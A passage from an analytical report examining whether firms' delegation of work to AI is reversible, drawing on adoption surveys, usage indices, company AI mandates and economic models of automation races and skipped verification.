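A falling catch rate could be a sensible response to a better tool. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and reviewers relax, so that they catch 50% of errors instead of 90%. The share of outputs with uncaught errors still falls, from 1% to 0.5%. To test whether the reviewers can still find errors as well as before, the insurer could run a second round in which they have plenty of time and know that errors are present. If they catch 90% again, lighter checking was a choice, and the insurer can reverse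 it by paying for more hours. If they catch fewer, they have lost some of their ability to find errors.

A reply to Krueger's post agreed that such tests would probably catch many oversight failures, but objected that they would concentrate on expected, easily staged failures and ignore institutional incentives. For example, a reviewer may correctly report a problem to an organization that responds slowly, or that refuses to respond for fear of legal liability.

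In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) suggest a simple measure that accounts for such failures, the product of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose people review half of a system's outputs and notice 80% of the errors in them, and their organization corrects half of the errors they report. Only 20% of all errors get corrected, but a test with planted errors would give 80% because it measures only detection.

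*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. Planting an error could reveal a shortage of time or expertise. To detect a lack of authority, the test would also have to record whether anyone stopped the system after the review, and how long that took. The World Economic Forum similarly wants oversight rules to require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Such a test would still be a poor measure of the fear of liability, because the managers who arranged it know that nobody will sue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that standard evaluation methods may be too simple for oversight, which depends on people and organizations as much as on software.

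Researchers could also watch what people do in ordinary work. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose recording which parts of a task people hand over, how they check the results, and whether they take control back, then comparing these records across levels of time pressure, stakes and perceived AI competence. They have not yet tried this. Several years of such records would show whether people take control back less often, and the planted errors would show whether they should have taken it back.

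### Rivals and recruits

A firm that refuses a better tool will lose business under either hypothesis. Competition produces a ratchet only if firms also lose business for keeping humans in control where AI has no advantage. This could happen if customers and suppliers reorganize around AI. For example, a parts manufacturer whose buyers use software that requires a quote within seconds cannot go back to a human sales team, however good and cheap the team is.

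Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not is unlikely to distinguish a ratchet from ordinary diffusion, because well-run firms may adopt sooner and would have grown faster anyway. It would be better to compare firms that use AI equally heavily but have different rules about who makes the final decision. The comparison would be stronger still if something outside the firms' control caused that difference, such as a licensing rule that applies in one region but not in the next.

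A fall in the number of trainees is also ambiguous, since demand for the work may have fallen too. Pay is a better guide, because if employers keep raising their offers for people who can work unaided and still cannot fill the posts, supply has fallen more than demand. Under ordinary diffusion, the higher pay would then attract new trainees, who would fill the posts once they had finished training. For an occupation that takes seven years to learn, data from 2023 to 2026 cannot show whether that will happen.

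### How much an observation should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that delegation in some occupation is a ratchet and an 80% chance that it is ordinary diffusion, so the odds are 1 to 4. AI then loses its advantage there, but most employers are still using it two years later. If this outcome has a 60% chance of happening under a ratchet and a 10% chance under ordinary diffusion, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, so the probability of a ratchet rises to 60%.

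Suppose instead that we had observed use rising while AI improved, which is 95% likely under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 20%. Ten more surveys with the same finding would not change it.

The first observation could instead have been that most employers returned to human work. That outcome has a probability of 40% under a ratchet and 90% under ordinary diffusion, so it would have lowered the chance of a ratchet from 20% to 10%. In this example, a reversal moves the odds less than continued use does.

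Ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent, so two reports on the same price rise count as one observation. Companies also choose which experiences to publicize, so a collection of published cases may be much less informative than its size suggests.

Some versions of gradual disempowerment are hard to test with a calculation like this. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a speculative paper set around 2049, argues that people could not see their disempowerment until it was irreversible. If nothing visible came before the loss, early data would look the same whether or not the argument was right. But in Sahoo's simulations human capacity declines for 15 to 20 years before the point of no return, and a decline that long should show up in tests of unaided performance.

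### Observations that look more telling than they are

Several kinds of evidence come up often in arguments about AI and work, and have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

- Layoff announcements. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Where AI really did replace the workers, both hypotheses predicted it, and what matters is how hard it would be to hire equally good people again.
- Announcements of rehiring, which people cite for the opposite conclusion. The company may have taken the work back from AI, or it may have hired people to check AI output that is still growing.
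- Satisfaction surveys. People can like a tool they could easily give up, and they can like one they could not work without. Ratings of trust have a similar weakness, since participants in the study by Chiatti and colleagues often chose to verify a system's answers even when they trusted it highly.
- Low abandonment while AI improves. Few people give up a tool that gets better every few months, whether or not they could.
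- Abandoned pilot projects. A company that drops AI after a three-month trial still has its staff and most of their skills, so its easy exit says little about a company that has relied on AI for five years.

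## How much work has been handed to language models

In OECD countries, most of them rich economies, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). The figures cover firms with ten or more employees outside finance. About 7% already used AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the figures include older kinds of AI. The OECD thinks general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot probably drove the increase since then.

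The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Until November 2025, the survey asked only whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services, which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and the share jumped to about 18%.

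On the new question, use grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Over a third of the apparent rise from 3.7% to 24.6% across the old and new questions comes from the change of wording. The question changed again on October 19, 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more businesses then answered that they did not know whether they used it.

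### Why firm and worker surveys disagree

Workers report much more AI use than firms do. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025, 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals. Two other sources give high figures for firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The Ramp AI Index, described in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), counts payments to AI companies by businesses that use the spending platform Ramp.

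| Source | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | A firm that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | about 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | A person who uses generative AI for work | about 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | A firm that actively uses AI, according to a senior executive | 69% |
| Ramp AI Index, September 2026 | A business in Ramp's data that paid for an AI product | over 50% |

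Much of the gap between the share of firms using AI and the share of workers using it comes from firm size. Suppose a town has one company with 90 employees, which uses AI, and nine companies with ten employees each, which don't. Only 10% of the companies use AI, but they employ half the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the 18% of US firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers.

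Workers also use AI where their employer has not adopted it. In the same Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, and those firms employed 41% of workers. That 41% includes employees who never use AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of people said they themselves use generative AI for work. Both figures could be right only if every employee at those firms used AI and no one elsewhere did. The surveys do not cover exactly the same workers, but the more likely explanation is that the person answering for a firm often does not know whether colleagues use AI.

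Estimates also depend on which firms are included. An OECD survey described in Inc. Arabia's *61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain early-stage adopters* found that 61% of small and medium-sized businesses used AI. The OECD's official figures for 2025 are 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The survey reached respondents through online platforms, so it over-represented firms that were already comfortable with digital tools. Ramp's customers may also be unusually comfortable with them. However, Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features built into other software, which would lower its figure.

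### Breadth and depth

These figures measure the share of firms or people who use AI at all. The amount of their work that AI does was still small for most users at the start of 2026. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but use averaged 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions surveyed.

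A small group of users has handed over much more work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, an OpenAI tool that can carry out a job in many steps by itself, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The table compares Codex with ChatGPT in June 2026. Tokens are the small units of text that a model produces.

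| Type of account | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organization outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The tasks are getting longer too. Between January and June, the share of individual Codex users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

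The 63.3% is a share of the tokens generated by two OpenAI products and excludes human work, so an organization could get nearly all of its AI output from Codex while people still do nearly all of its work. Long jobs also use a lot of computation, as OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* notes, so a few heavy users can produce most of the tokens.

Hours worked are a somewhat better measure. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, but the ratio at least counts human work as well. Anthropic and OpenAI are extreme cases because they sell these tools and their staff know them unusually well. They may show what heavy use would look like at other firms, if it spreads to them.

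Whether firms can reverse their adoption of AI depends more on how deeply they use it than on how widely. A firm that uses a chatbot for marketing copy can cancel its subscription without changing anything else. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Meng and Chen listed reorganization among the processes that can make AI adoption hard to reverse, and a firm that has reorganized has more to undo if it stops using AI. Because the companies were all Anthropic customers, the interviews cannot show how common such reorganization is.

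### Work handed over and work shared

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has the longest record of how much people delegate. A classifier sorts conversations into five patterns, which Anthropic combines into two groups.

- Automation includes directive use, in which the user assigns a task and Claude completes it with little further input, and feedback loops, in which the user sends back short corrections such as "make it more casual".
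- Augmentation includes task iteration, in which the two work on something together, validation, in which Claude gives feedback on the user's work, and learning, in which Claude explains something.

Anthropic (2026) compared the first year of samples from Claude.ai, its chat service, in the January 2026 edition.

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
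| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Directive use of Claude, in which users hand over whole tasks, had increased by August 2025, and users seemed to be rapidly learning to delegate. Three months later, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory between conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. This collaborative use, called augmentation, then edged up to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

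The chat figures probably understate delegation, because some work has moved elsewhere. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was shifting from Claude.ai to the company's programming interface, which other software uses to send requests to Claude. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of use through this interface was automation. That share fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small requests, and the index labels them as separate tasks. The automated share can therefore change when software divides the work differently, even if people delegate as much as before.

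Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares how much Claude decides for itself in different products, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), though its main text gives no new overall split. Claude Code averages 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more of the same task, and the rest from them producing different things. For a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has one human prompt. The gap remains when the products run the same model. People seem to hand over more partly because of the product they use, and a firm could change that without giving up AI.

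Other studies distinguish delegation from collaboration differently. OpenAI counts everything done in Codex as agentic, even though only 60.3% of exchanges there used an external tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. The Census Bureau asks firms to describe their own use of AI, and 66% of those using it said that it only augmented workers' tasks. These percentages aren't comparable, because one describes conversations, another describes a product, and the third relies on firms' own accounts of their AI use.

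The March edition found that Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give Claude a whole task and more likely to refine their work with it. They also got successful results more often, even on similar tasks. This is slight evidence against the idea that reliance on AI simply grows with experience. But early users may always have worked this way, and dissatisfied ones may have left.

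### People and firms that stop

The clearest dip in an official series came in the summer of 2025, when the share of large US firms (at least 250 employees) that used AI to produce goods or services fell from about 14% to about 12%, according to a chart discussed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). Each point on the chart averages six surveys, which together cover the Bureau's whole panel of 1.2 million businesses, so the dip is unlikely to come only from asking different firms each time. Some firms may have stopped using AI, or decided that their use of it didn't count as "producing goods or services".

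The question changed in November 2025, so that series ended before anyone could see whether the fall would continue. On the new, broader question, use among firms of the same size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The earlier fall was therefore not the start of a general decline, though some firms could have stopped for good while others started.

The share of firms using AI can rise even while many firms stop using it. If 200 of 1,000 firms use AI, the total rises to 240 when 40 of them stop during the year and 80 others start, or when none stop and 40 start. The published share would be 24% in both cases, but in the first, a fifth of users gave up AI within a year, which would be good evidence that firms can stop using it. The Census Bureau could tell the two cases apart by linking each business's answers, because it surveys each one every 12 weeks.

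Comparing firms' plans with their later use of AI gives an indirect check on whether many have given it up. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares how many businesses expected to use AI with how many did six months later. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. The close match in 2025 makes it unlikely that a wave of firms unexpectedly gave up AI, unless about as many others unexpectedly took it up. A firm that engaged in anticipatory disinvestment in 2023, cutting training because it expected AI to spread quickly, would have been relying on a forecast that was too high.

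A firm that tries ten AI projects and drops seven still uses AI in the other three, so counting cancelled projects is different from counting firms that have stopped using AI. Changing suppliers can also be mistaken for giving up AI. In the Ramp data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI leveled off late in 2025, while Anthropic's share grew to the highest of any provider tracked. A business that switched from OpenAI to Anthropic would be a lost customer for OpenAI, but it would not have taken any work back from AI.

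Usage records have the opposite gap, since they omit people who have quit. Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users, for example, leaves out anyone who signed up a year earlier and no longer uses Claude. The Census, OECD, Ramp and Anthropic figures also don't show how many former users come back. Returns would be informative, because someone who tried working without AI and then resumed might have found that they could no longer manage without it, or simply that a newer model was better.

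### The shape of the curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. The standard version is the logistic curve,

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where y is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is the date at which use reaches half the ceiling.

The OECD figures fit a logistic curve well, but a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit almost any three numbers. The curve through 8.7%, 14.2% and 20.2% levels off at about 32%. If the last figure had been 22.2%, the ceiling would be about 88%. A change in survey wording could easily produce that two-point difference, which would change the forecast from most firms never using the technology to nearly all of them using it. The lower ceiling already looks doubtful, since adoption has passed 35% in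 Denmark, Finland and Sweden.

Adoption rose by 6.0 percentage points in 2025, slightly more than the 5.5 points in 2024. Its growth rate fell from 63% to 42%, but percentage growth falls from the very beginning of a logistic curve, so the slowdown does not show that adoption is about to level off. Industries are also at different stages. In Sweden, 87.9% of information and communication firms use AI, which leaves little room for further adoption, while use in construction across the OECD grew by 59.1% in a year.

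Such estimates can change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person would be roughly equal across American states in two to five years. It modeled the gap between states as shrinking by a constant proportion every three months. With three more months of data, the estimate rose to five to nine years.

A longer data series would allow a more precise estimate of the ceiling. But it would not distinguish a ratchet, in which work handed to AI is hard to take back, from ordinary diffusion, because both would produce the same rising curve while AI keeps improving.

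### Tasks and decisions

People can hand over a task without handing over a decision. A manager who has Claude translate a contract delegates the whole task, but the terms were settled beforehand. A manager who discusses a reorganization with Claude for an hour may adopt its plan in full. Anthropic's classifier would probably count the translation as automation and the discussion as augmentation, although the discussion gives AI more influence over the company.

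The autonomy scale in the June report is a more relevant measure. Translations and calculations score low, while websites, games and presentations score high because they require many choices. But most of these choices are about the product, such as how a page should look. A high score does not show whether Claude had any say in what the company sells or whom it hires.

Some uses come close to business decisions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 45% of firms using AI apply it to strategy and business development. In the March report, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of use through the programming interface in three months. One was finding and contacting sales prospects, and the other was trading and market operations, in which Claude monitors positions and proposes specific investments. Neither source shows how closely people review the output before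 it is used. A trader might study each proposal, approve it at a glance, or never see it because software places the order.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, but none of these surveys and usage studies measures it. The result would depend heavily on which decisions counted as major. If an investment fund lets AI place 10,000 small trades while its partners decide on one merger, AI has made more than 99.9% of the decisions but possibly none of the important ones. Researchers might instead survey firms about a short, fixed list of common decisions, such as hiring, setting prices, granting credit and choosing suppliers. They could ask who made the first proposal, how often a person changed it, and whether anyone had the authority and time to refuse it. Repeating the survey with the same firms would show whether they were handing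 decisions over to AI and whether they were taking any back.

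## Whether competition forces firms to automate

Managers may automate more than they would like because they fear that rivals will overtake them, but this fear could be widespread and still be mistaken. The prediction about competitive pressure therefore has two parts: firms feel pressure to automate, and firms that hold back lose business. Surveys of executives can provide evidence of the pressure, but only comparisons between firms can show whether those that hold back lose business.

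### Fear of falling behind

At the start of 2026, only a minority of chief executives said they felt mainly fear of falling behind on AI investment, according to BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). The consulting firm asked 2,360 executives, including 640 CEOs, which description best fitted how they felt.

| CEOs in | Confident that AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
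|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

CEOs in India and Greater China reported pressure least often and confidence most often. Most of them seem to invest because they expect AI to be useful, which is how new technologies ordinarily spread. But a CEO who felt both confident and afraid may have reported only the stronger feeling, so the table may understate fear.

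Other survey questions produced higher figures. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, 65% of 2,500 CEOs feared that their business was missing opportunities by investing too little. In a Dataiku survey of 900 CEOs, described in Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs*, 56% thought competitors had a stronger AI strategy. Neither result shows that CEOs delegated work against their own judgment. Cisco and Dataiku also sell products for AI projects, so they benefit when executives worry about falling behind. IBM, another vendor, tells chief executives that AI "rewards decisiveness and penalizes hesitation".

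Yotzov and colleagues, who ran their survey with help from central banks, had no product to promote. Executives at a quarter of the firms surveyed expected to go without AI until about the end of 2028. Some may work in industries where AI is of little use, and some may be wrong about their prospects. Still, few of them can believe that going without AI will ruin their business.

### Two company mandates

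In late March 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent staff a memo about AI in which he warned that "stagnation is slow-motion failure". Before asking for more people, he wrote, "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". He also called effective use of AI a fundamental expectation of everyone at the company and said that performance reviews would include questions about it (Fortune, 2025).

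Part of Lütke's reasoning in the memo concerned Shopify's own growth, although the memo reads like a response to rivals. In the text reposted as Readwise's *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, he compares the company to the Red Queen's race in the Alice stories, in which people must keep running to stay in the same place. He says employees have to keep up with Shopify's growth of 20% to 40% a year.

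Shopify was also moving in this direction before the memo. Its engineers used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, a year before ChatGPT came out, and First Round reports that adoption soon reached 80%. By November 2025, the company's headcount had been "flat to down" for over two years, according to BetaKit's *Shopify stock slides as company beats Q3 revenue outlook*. That trend began before the hiring rule, though the rule may have reinforced it.

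By late 2026, Lütke had played down the part of the mandate about performance reviews, saying that the AI question on the review form had never counted (Dobler, *Tobi Lütke*, 2026). He remained enthusiastic about AI. In a podcast interview released on November 22, he said that the job of writing code line by line was over, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Shopify執行長稱「程式設計師」時代已結束 AI讓多年開發工程縮短至一個週末*, 2026).

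Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, issued a similar mandate on April 28, 2025, when its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced in a memo that the company would be "AI-first". According to Fortune's summary, Duolingo would phase out contractors for work that AI could handle, approve new hires only if teams showed that they could not automate the work, and grade employees on their use of AI. Some longtime users said in response that they were deleting the app. In August, von Ahn said that the memo had lacked context and that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*).

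In April 2026, von Ahn dropped the grading of AI use after employees asked whether he wanted them to use AI for its own sake. He told them the most important thing was to do their job as well as possible, and that AI could often help. "But if it can't, I'm not going to force you to do that," he said, as quoted in *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026).

Duolingo kept using AI where it seemed to work. Its engineers built a bot that assesses the risk of proposed code changes, and the average wait to merge a change fell from 18 to 12 hours. Deitke (2026), in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, reports that the number of defects did not rise.

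Von Ahn dropped the compulsory part of his policy within a year, which suggests that competition was not forcing him to keep it. Neither company is a clear case of managers delegating more to AI than they wanted, because both chief executives were eager to use it from the start. Employees had more reason to feel forced, but Munis cites a global survey by the software company WalkMe in which over a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer.

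### Whether firms that hold back lose

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives estimated that AI had raised productivity at their firms by an average of 0.29% over three years. If the whole gain came from the 69% of firms that used AI, productivity at those firms rose by an average of about 0.4%. A firm that didn't use AI would have fallen behind them by less than 0.15% a year, which is hardly enough to drive it out of business. Even in information and communications, the British industry with the largest reported gain, the average was 0.8% over three years.

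These figures are rough because executives chose among five ranges, such as a rise of less than 5%, and the researchers converted each range to a single number. An average can also hide a few firms whose large gains could threaten their competitors. The survey ended in January 2026, before the rapid growth in the use of AI agents that Johnston and colleagues recorded at OpenAI.

Executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with an average productivity gain of 1.4%. Most (60%) still expected no effect at their own firm, while 12% expected a gain of more than 5%. If that 12% are right, holding back on automation could put some of their competitors at a disadvantage that did not exist in 2025.

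British firms that used AI were more productive than firms that did not, and their productivity grew faster in 2025. But the reason may be that well-run firms adopted AI sooner. The executives estimated that AI contributed little to their firms' productivity growth, which supports this explanation.

Stock prices are an even less direct measure. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Eisfeldt and others, which found that firms whose workers do many tasks AI could affect gained about 5% in relative value in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Hardly any firm could have reorganized its work that quickly, so the gain reflected what investors expected AI to do.

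The results of individual companies are no better as a test. Shopify and Duolingo had similar AI mandates but opposite fortunes, and no one can separate the effect of AI from everything else each company did. Shopify's revenue grew by 32% in the third quarter of 2025 and again in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached $3.7 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x*. Duolingo's shares fell by about 75% between May 2025 and February 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Duolingo Sued by Investors*, describes a lawsuit in which investors allege that low-quality AI content and constant sales prompts made the app worse. The investors also accuse executives of hiding how much aggressive monetization had slowed user growth, according to Romero (2026), in *Pension fund accuses Duolingo of burying user-growth crisis*.

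### Job cuts and returns

The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at businesses with at least $1 billion in annual revenue to find out whether companies that cut jobs got more out of AI. Among those whose companies had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, according to Angelo (2026) in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*. Companies with high returns had cut jobs about as often as companies with small or worsening returns. The biggest gains were at companies that used AI to make their workers more productive.

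This is weak evidence that a large company can keep its staff without falling behind competitors. Executives judged their own companies' returns, and those who had spent heavily on AI had a motive to overstate them. Fast-growing companies may have had both better returns and more work for their staff. Gartner also sells advice on getting value from technology, and its finding that layoffs are not enough gives executives a reason to buy more of that advice.

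The comparison also leaves out companies that had not tried AI, so it provides no evidence about what happens to them. It does not show that AI did the work of the people who left, either. Microsoft and Meta, for example, have said they needed to cut staff to free up cash while spending heavily on AI infrastructure. Helen Poitevin, who worked on the study, described the cuts as mostly small, one-time reductions.

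Low returns do not prove that firms can safely hold back from automating, either. Suppose every supermarket in a city adopts a tool that lowers its costs by 2%, and competition then lowers prices by 2%. No supermarket earns more, but one without the tool would have higher costs than the others. This objection applies less to the figures from Yotzov and colleagues, who asked about the volume of sales per employee, which can rise even when customers get the whole benefit.

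### A model of a layoff race

Competition could lead firms to automate too much even if all of them foresaw the harm. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), the harm comes from laid-off workers spending less. The lost sales are spread across all firms, while each firm keeps the full saving from its own layoffs.

Suppose N identical firms each choose a share α of tasks to automate. A firm's profit, per task, changes by

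sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2.

Here s is the saving on an automated task, ᾱ is the average share automated across all firms, ℓ is the spending the industry loses per displaced worker, and k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Since the firm bears only 1/N of the sales lost through its own layoffs, it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would choose a lower share, (s − ℓ)/k.

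In an example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. Then s is 0.70 of the wage and ℓ is 0.35 of the wage. With the added assumption that k equals the wage, their equations give these results.

| Firms in the industry | Tasks automated | Profit gained, as a share of the original wage bill | Fall in workers' income |
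|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2% | 46.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 49% |

In the most competitive industry, firms automate twice as much as they would if they decided together. The lost sales cancel their entire gain, and workers lose almost half their income.

In this model, a firm's best choice is the same whether its rivals automate everything or nothing, so fear of rivals does not drive automation, and assurances that they would hold back would not stop it. A firm in a crowded industry that refused to automate would give up profit equal to 24.5% of its original wage bill. That loss arises because AI does the same work for less than a third of the cost, and ordinary diffusion also predicts a loss in that case. If the price of AI rose to the level of wages, s would be zero and every firm would return to human labor, because the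 model includes no cost of switching back.

A voluntary agreement would fail because each firm would profit by breaking it. Universal basic income would support displaced workers but leave the incentive to automate unchanged. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms would narrow the gap without closing it. In the model, only a tax on each automated task closes it, set equal to the sales that other firms lose when the task is automated. In the example, this tax is 35% of the wage when there are very many firms.

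The size of the effect depends on how much of their income workers spend on their own industry's products. Few workers spend half. If they spend 2%, firms in a competitive industry automate only 1.4 percentage points more than they would jointly choose. The rest of the lost spending then hurts other industries, so the model describes a whole economy better than a single market.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see signs of such a race at Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Shortly before the cuts, only 8% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firm by more than 5% over three years.

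### When skipping checks pays

Competition may also affect how carefully people check AI output. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did. The players are individual AI users, though the same reasoning could apply to firms.

Suppose two firms, A and B, produce market research that they and their clients rely on. Each firm earns 5 if both check their AI output. A firm that skips the checks saves 3, but its errors cost each firm 2. These numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff.

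| | Firm B checks | Firm B skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Firm A skips checks | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each firm earns 1 more by skipping the checks, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore skip them and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had run the checks.

Liability could remove the incentive to skip checks. If a firm had to compensate the other for the loss of 2 that its errors cause, skipping checks would leave it 1 worse off instead of 1 better off. But it would compensate only for errors that people trace to it. If they trace a fraction p of the errors, the firm gains 1 − 2p by skipping checks, so liability deters skipping only when they trace more than half.

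Customers could also pay more for careful human work. In this example, a premium of more than 1 for checked research would be enough. They would need to know which research someone had checked, and Hila warns that errors can spread unnoticed when good and bad products look alike. Disclosure rules and audits would help customers tell the difference. Two firms that deal with each other for years might keep checking without any of this, because each could stop if the other did. That arrangement is harder to maintain among thousands of firms.

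Nothing in the payoff table makes a return to checking expensive. If a new liability law made it unprofitable to skip checks, firms could start checking again at once, provided their staff still knew how. Hila adds two forces that could make the trap last longer. One is that people who delegate heavily may lose the ability to judge the results. The other is the advantage of working the way everyone else does, which gives the value of delegation as

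P/C + r × n,

where P is the quality of the results, C the effort they take, n the number of people who delegate, and r the benefit that each additional delegator brings to the others. Suppose P/C falls from 10 to 7 as errors accumulate, while r × n rises from 0 to 5. Delegation is now worth 12 instead of 10, even though the work has become worse. That would be a ratchet if checked work, once the better choice, could no longer compete. The model is purely theoretical, and Hila does not estimate any of these quantities.

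### Imitation and investor pressure

Firms may copy each other without knowing whether AI gives anyone an advantage. Soon after Lütke published his memo, Box, Fiverr and the prime minister of Canada released their own versions, and First Round says such memos have become a genre. The others had weeks at most to see whether Shopify's policy worked, so its results can't have persuaded them.

CEOs also have personal reasons to invest in AI when their competitors do. Half of the CEOs in the BCG survey believed their job security depended on getting AI right, and 78% in the Dataiku survey thought an AI failure could cost them their job by the end of 2026. Boards may more easily forgive a CEO who made the same mistake as every competitor than one who alone refused to invest. Meng and Chen include a similar career risk in their model of investment firms. In the Dataiku survey, the share of CEOs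 confident about deploying AI agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, so some may be investing in systems they doubt.

Investors can push companies toward AI and later away from it. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *CEOs to double down on AI spending in 2026* reports that 68% of CEOs surveyed by the advisory firm Teneo planned to spend more on AI in 2026, but that Teneo's chairwoman, Ursula Burns, said investors were becoming impatient for returns. But only 6% of the executives BCG surveyed planned to reduce AI investment if it did not pay off within 12 months, and 24% would commit more resources or hire outside experts. They may reasonably think that a year is too short a trial, and they may also be afraid to stop before other companies do.

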